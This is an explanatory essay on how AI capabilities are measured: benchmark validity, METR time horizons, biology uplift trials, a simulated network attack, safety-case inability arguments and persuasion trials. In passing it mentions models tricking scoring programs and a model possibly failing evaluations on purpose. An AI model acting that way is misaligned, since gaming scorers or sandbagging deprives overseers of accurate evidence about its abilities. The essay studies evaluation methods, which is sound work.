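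The four work-related benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. A simple average of a model's other 11 scores predicted 77% of the variation in its score on a work-related benchmark, and a set of three factors predicted 81%. The simple average did slightly better under other statistical methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. The 11 scores included the other work-related benchmarks, so the prediction wasn't based on academic tests alone. Zhu acknowledges that comparing benchmarks with one another can't show whether any of them predicts how well a model does professional work.

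### Whether a test measures the right thing

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A reasoning test lacks it if models can pass by recalling answers, or if good reasoners fail because they format their answers incorrectly.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 31% of the articles compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

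Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These checks matter because many leaderboard differences are small. If two models score 80% and 84% on separate samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the higher score could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues also give an example of how results on a fair sample of one kind of problem can be misleading about another kind. People take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

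SWE-bench Verified is a more realistic test. Its problems come from real software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of about 500 in the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed.

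The faulty checks affect at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate probably doesn't apply to the rest. A model that fixed every problem correctly could still fail the checks on all 82, but a model that had seen the original programmers' fixes could pass some of them by reproducing the form of solution the checks accept. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorized fixes rather than better programming. Because faulty checks lower scores and memorized fixes raise them, nobody can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a few points.

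Even with perfect checks, the benchmark would test only part of a programmer's job. Someone has already found the problem, described it and decided it is worth fixing. The checks show whether the new code works in the cases they cover, but not whether other programmers can maintain it or whether users will want the result.

### More code and somewhat more software

Studies of finished work can include the parts that a benchmark leaves out. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software output. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't increase to match.

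We would expect this if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. The total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the remaining 64% of the work would limit the increase in releases to 56%. A model could then get a perfect score on every coding test without raising output much further.

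The 36% is only an illustration, though, and 180% is the top of a range. Coding activity is also a rough measure of progress. If programmers use AI to make many small changes of little value, activity will rise faster than releases even when nothing else delays the work. Downloads depend on how much software people want and whether they hear about it, and a better coding model may not affect either.

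The same figures are still evidence that the models are useful, since 30% more releases is a substantial gain. The gain could also grow if models take over testing and review, because a smaller share of the work would then be done without them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The contrast between written tests and practical results is sharpest in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems that arise in laboratory experiments. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. More recent models have scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

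Models can also help novices with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

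Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

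Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show whether models helped or hindered. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

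Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

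The models were also old by late 2026. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models didn't make novices reliably competent in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about later models.

### Where the participants went wrong

Test scores and practical results can differ because the model lacks a skill that the work requires, because the user doesn't get the model to do all it can, or because another part of the work limits progress. Hong and colleagues discuss the last two possibilities. Their participants may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better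 than text does.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA-assembly task, which begins with a step that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose which of 17 listed DNA fragments would fit together and then choose a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and some then used those in the laboratory.

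| Stage reached by the group with language models | People |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials for DNA assembly | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded, or 21%. On the new count, 12 of the 29 with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad plans seem to have caused many of the failures, though 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

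Many of the bad plans came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much less reliable when a participant's prompt was poor. The participants' difficulty in using the models was therefore partly due to the models' lack of skill, since a better model needs less help from its user. This is a reason to expect larger benefits from newer models, but it doesn't show how large they would be in a laboratory.

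In Zhang's results, models working alone did better on many of the computer-based tasks than novices who were using models, so the novices were missing correct answers that the models could have given. Novices should miss fewer of these answers on computer tasks as models do more of the work themselves. In a laboratory, a novice still has to carry out the physical steps, so a better answer from the model may only mean that the novice fails at a later step.

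Researchers have begun later trials but seem not to have finished one in a laboratory with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial by the AI company Reflection in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared help from Reflection's Beam model and from Kimi K3, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that firm. The difference between the models wasn't statistically significant, one participant's result was far from the others', and comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

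A larger trial could separate the causes by adding two groups. One would receive instructions that experts had confirmed to be correct. If its members still failed, practical skill would be what limited them. In the other group, an experienced user would prompt the model with the participants' questions. If its members did much better than novices who wrote their own prompts, the model would have had the necessary information and the novices would have failed to get it out. If expert instructions helped but expert prompting didn't, the most likely explanation would be that the model lacked the information.

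Software and science need similar comparisons, because more of one input may not produce more of the final result. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages were about reading and writing. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the researchers point out that gains in some tasks may have little effect on scientific progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

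## Evaluations of long tasks and plans

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people and reports the length of task each model can complete. It does this because a benchmark score of 80% doesn't show how much of a person's work a model could take over. The task lengths it reports have grown very quickly. How much they show about planning depends on how METR arrives at them and what the tasks leave out.

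### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each one has been solved. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task.

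METR then runs a model six times on each task and looks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for a task and β determines how fast success falls each time t doubles. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

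The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points set β at about 0.4, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

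METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the answer completely.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for five hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

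Opus 4.5's reported 80% horizon is 27 minutes. If the model made random errors at a constant rate, that horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The figure is probably lower because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model.

METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that the model's success on tasks near that length depended on the task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every attempt, six attempts at the same task would all turn out the same way only about 3% of the time.

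A model with a two-hour horizon will complete some two-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than having an even chance at each. A model that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks something the task needs, and trying again is unlikely to help.

### The longest horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Later figures are much higher, but METR has changed its tasks and analysis over time, so the rows below aren't strictly comparable.

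| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now solve nearly all of METR's tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A different result on one of those five would change the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. Cotra adds that the human completion times are more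 often guesses for long tasks than for short ones.

With so little data on the longest tasks, the estimates depend more on how the data are analyzed. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older ones less. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks. New tasks would help, but timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work.

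On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a week" is usually someone's judgement of how long a task would take rather than a measured time.

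The doubling time also depends on which models and tasks are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. METR (2026), using a larger task suite, found 89 days for the period since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at 3.6 months and seventeenfold at 89 days. All three rates are very fast, but they would produce quite different forecasts for the end of 2027.

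### Planning or persistence?

A long task may be just a short task repeated many times. METR tries to exclude such tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The twenty-disc Hanoi run would be a borderline long task at best, since each move depends on the last but the rule for choosing it never changes. METR's own example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Besides persisting, the solver has to form a theory, test it and give it up if it is wrong.

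Still, someone else has done much of the planning before the solver starts. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a task from the suite in which the solver writes code to match payments across time zones and currencies. The task has many edge cases and takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But the instructions are 3,000 words long, and the solver doesn't have to decide whether the company needs a payment system or what the system should do.

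Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty. A task can take a person a day because it involves a hundred tedious rules, or because it needs one idea that takes hours to find. METR's scale gives both tasks the same length, though a model might find the first easy and the second impossible. This is a fair criticism of reading a horizon as the amount of thinking a model can do. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because models have improved on a varied set of tasks and not just the tedious ones.

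Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways in which the original tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score the tasks, which leaves little room for value judgements. No other agents cooperate or compete with the solver. Few tasks involve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A puzzle differs from a political campaign in nearly the same ways. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a set of tests.

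Another limitation of the human times is that METR's professionals start each task without prior context. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that someone who already knows the field may be as much as ten times faster, so a 40-hour task might take that person four hours.

The November suite includes a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

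METR has also tested models on an open-ended project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

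The models were better value than people only on budgets below $3,300 at most. Beyond that, an extra dollar bought more progress when spent on a person. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. But if agents use up their good ideas early, a horizon measured on tasks with a definite end will overstate what they can do on an open-ended project.

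### Estimating a long task from its parts

Some tasks are so hard that a model almost never finishes them. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who runs it fifty times will probably see only failures and learn very little. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed two ways to address this problem.

The *milestone method* divides a task into stages. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier ones already complete, measures how often it gets through, and multiplies the results:

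P(task) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Suppose a task has three stages and the model gets through each one 10% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the whole task. A few dozen attempts at each stage are enough to produce this estimate, while measuring the rate directly would take thousands of attempts at the whole task.

In the other method, an expert helps when the model gets stuck. The model proposes N possible next actions and the expert picks the best. The evaluator then multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/N for each pick, as if only one of the N proposals would have worked. If the expert picks three times, from ten proposals each time, the estimate is one in a thousand.

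*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) tested both methods on tasks that models solve often enough for the true success rate to be known. The milestone method underestimated that rate on many of the tasks, partly because it assumes there is only one route to a solution. If a model completes the listed stages 10% of the time but also has a 20% chance of finding a shortcut that skips them, its real chance of success is 28%.

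The expert method underestimated success on every task. If four of the ten proposals would have worked at each of three steps, the model's chance of making three good choices unaided is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The method's estimate is 0.1%, which is 1/64 of that.

Estimates based on milestones could also be too high, because the evaluator sets up each stage cleanly, while a model working alone has to continue from its own earlier work, mistakes included. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, though, the errors that Højmark and colleagues found are more worrying, because they make a dangerous ability look rarer than it is.

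### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

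Before Mythos Preview, every model's completion rate was zero, so the average number of steps completed was a better sign that a success was close. But that average is hard to convert into a chance of finishing. If every step were equally difficult and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would pass each one about 95% of the time and finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 didn't finish any, presumably because a few steps are much harder than the rest and stopped nearly every attempt. When a new model can get past such a step, its completion rate can jump even if it is only slightly better at everything else.

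The token budget also made a large difference. AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged about 10 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 16 steps with 100 million.

AISI's network has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview therefore showed that it can complete a long attack when nobody is actively defending the network, but not that it would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

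### When failure can rule out a danger

AI companies' safety frameworks list abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and a company can try to show that its model doesn't have them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument. The argument is that causing a particular harm would require being able to do some easier task, and the model can't do that task, so it can't cause the harm.

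Someone who can't steer a car around an empty car park can't drive it across a city at rush hour, but plenty of learners who can manage the car park would still be unsafe in the city. Similarly, passing an easier test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. It only means that the company can no longer point to failure on that test as evidence of safety, and needs harder tests or better safeguards.

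The argument holds only if the easier task is truly necessary. A person might do the parts of a job that a model can't, so failure at autonomous work is weak evidence of how much help the model could give. The evaluators must also have made a serious attempt to get the model to succeed. Opus 4.6 would have looked considerably weaker on AISI's network with a tenth of the computing budget. A poorly suited harness can also make a model look weaker, as happened to Astra on ARC-AGI-3. An attacker could use a better set-up than the evaluator did. A model might also fail on purpose, which extra tokens wouldn't reveal.

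Failures can also be due to chance. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate can be too high if someone can easily make many attempts and tell which one worked, because a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

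These are reasons to run more and better tests, but the argument is still useful. If a model fails hundreds of well-supported attempts at a task that a harder one requires, it is very unlikely to be able to do the harder one. That conclusion can become outdated, though, because it covers only one model with the tools available at the time. No model had beaten AISI's network, for example, until a single new model did.

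### Plans in a world that reacts

Simulated businesses add some of what METR's tasks lack, such as limited money and decisions whose effects show up weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock, price and keep running. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run lost money, ending with $476.

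The individual decisions weren't difficult. Models failed because they misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and then seldom recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when a model's context window filled up, so a longer memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Newer models are steadier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 after a simulated year in a revised version of the test. This was a large improvement, but Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000. Simulated customers also do only what a programmer has provided for. When Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a real shop in its office in 2025, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into giving them discounts.

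Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make private deals and then all move at once, so each player has to plan around people who may be lying. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, a system that played 40 games against people online. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. An AI system can therefore do well against opponents who scheme and react. But a separate planning program, not the language model, chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to suit them. That planning program was possible because the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning were fixed in advance.

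*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) tests how well models and people predict future events, so the answers can't be in any training data. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model scored 0.101. If models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

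Good forecasts would help any planner, but a planner also has to estimate how much a different action would change the outcome. A campaign manager who knows how likely a candidate is to win still needs to know how much a different leaflet would change the odds. A forecasting tournament can't score an answer to that, because the campaign sends out only one leaflet.

One striking long task of 2026 had very little of this uncertainty. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, in 11 days. The port came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day, which is evidence against the view that models lose track of a task after a few hours. But a port starts with a working program, which settles almost every question about what the new one should do. Bun also has a large collection of tests, so the agents could find out within minutes whether a piece worked. Porting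 is therefore much closer to a very large bounded problem than to an open-ended task. The result is strong evidence that size alone won't stop a system that has a good verifier.

### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. These tasks are messier than a port and probably closer to what people mean by long work. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

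Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit is crude because it uses only two points. Naam's more careful analysis also gives 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. For Google, Naam finds about nine minutes.

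Naam compares these with the 80% horizons that benchmark scores would predict, which are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap is real, but part of it comes from how task length is measured. If researchers time tasks by how long they would need, and METR's contractors take up to ten times as long, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. The predicted horizons are also estimates, based on a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the horizon. And researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

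Even so, a gap of three would matter, and Naam finds it has been widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

The usefulness of a 46% success rate depends on how much effort it takes to find the failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. If the researcher can check the agent's result in half an hour and redoes the task when it's wrong, using the agent saves almost an hour on average. If the check takes an hour and a half, using the agent takes slightly longer on average than doing the task alone.

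## Trials of persuasion

Since 2024, researchers have tested how well language models persuade real people in trials with more than 150,000 participants. These trials measure persuasion directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from puzzles or benchmark scores. But each trial fixes the topic, conversation length and measure of success, so the task is much closer to a bounded problem than a real campaign is.

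### How a trial measures persuasion

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, have a typed conversation, and rate the statement again. A computer randomly assigns each person to a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that chats about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their final ratings beyond chance comes from the argument.

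Suppose the group the model tries to persuade and the control group both start at an average of 45, and the first ends at 58 and the control group at 46. The effect is 12 points, but without a control group the researchers would have credited the model with 13. An average effect of 12 points could mean that the model moved everyone by 12, or that it moved a quarter of the participants by 48 and the rest by nothing.

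### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, provides the strongest comparison with people. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three used ten statements about British policy, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to persuade by giving information. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

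The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the statements they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

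| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares the debaters only with models in the same experiment. The models led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

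No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined earlier studies, found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Those studies varied a great deal, and interactive conversations tended to persuade better than single messages, so their use of older models and static text may explain much of the contrast with later findings.

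### Speed, length and facts

The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested models that had to write short messages at the debaters' pace. Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

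The slower models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This suggests that models beat the experts mainly by saying more, and that with equal time and space they argue about as well as a coached champion. A real campaign would have no reason to slow its model down, but it could let its human staff paste in prepared answers, which the trial didn't allow.

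The number of claims looks less decisive in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories. A version of the model that gave short answers wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, but it wasn't detectably less persuasive. Only a version that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse. Facts therefore seem to matter, though a model may not need so many of them.

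### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's effect was more than three times as large because more people donated and donors gave larger amounts. However, the canvassers had to type, so the result doesn't show how they would have done in person.

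*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with real petitions. To sign, people had to give a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The model versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (plausible range about −0.5 to 0.55) and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies (about −0.6 to 0.8). With so few data points, a moderate link remains possible. But other evidence suggests that the two effects differ. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst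 of the eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

A trial that measures only opinions can therefore be misleading about actions. Even these actions required little effort or sacrifice, since a signature takes a minute and the donors were giving away a bonus they had just received.

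### Many people or one person

A small average effect can decide a close vote, even if the campaign doesn't know which voters will switch. Suppose 5% of voters in a referendum talk to a persuasive model and one in ten of them switches sides. That moves half a percent of all voters and changes the gap between the two sides by one percentage point.

Making many attempts at persuasion helps most when it doesn't matter who is persuaded. If a message gets 1% of people to send money, a fraudster who writes to 1,000 people can expect about ten payments. But a fraudster who needs the finance director of a particular company to send money has a 1% chance, and a second attempt may be less likely to work because the first has put the director on guard.

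The trials mostly give evidence about the first kind of persuasion. They report averages over people who agreed to take part, on questions where changing one's mind has few consequences. We can't use a 13-point average on a policy question to estimate the chance that a model could get an official to leak a password. That chance could be far lower than the average suggests or, for a few vulnerable people, much higher.

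### Does a more capable model persuade better?

The first large test of whether persuasiveness rises steadily with a model's general ability found little sign that it does. Such a rise would let researchers use benchmark scores to identify a dangerously persuasive model before running a trial. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American politics for a study with 25,982 participants. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which most models could already do.

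Conversations leave more room for improvement than single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Across three experiments with 76,977 British participants, they compared the effects of model size, training, prompts and information about the listener:

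| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Change in the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | Higher for larger models with the same later training |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.50 | Down 12.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | Down 2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance | Up 4.9 points |
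| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | Down 16 points for the March GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | |

The first row gives the average across all models, 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The slope was similar when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same later training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points and could have been zero. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet at the average rate it would take about 160 times as much computing power to match the difference between them. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, so the gain could be a side effect of training for other purposes.

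The third row does show the effect of aiming at persuasion. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor picked one. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. For leading companies' models, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

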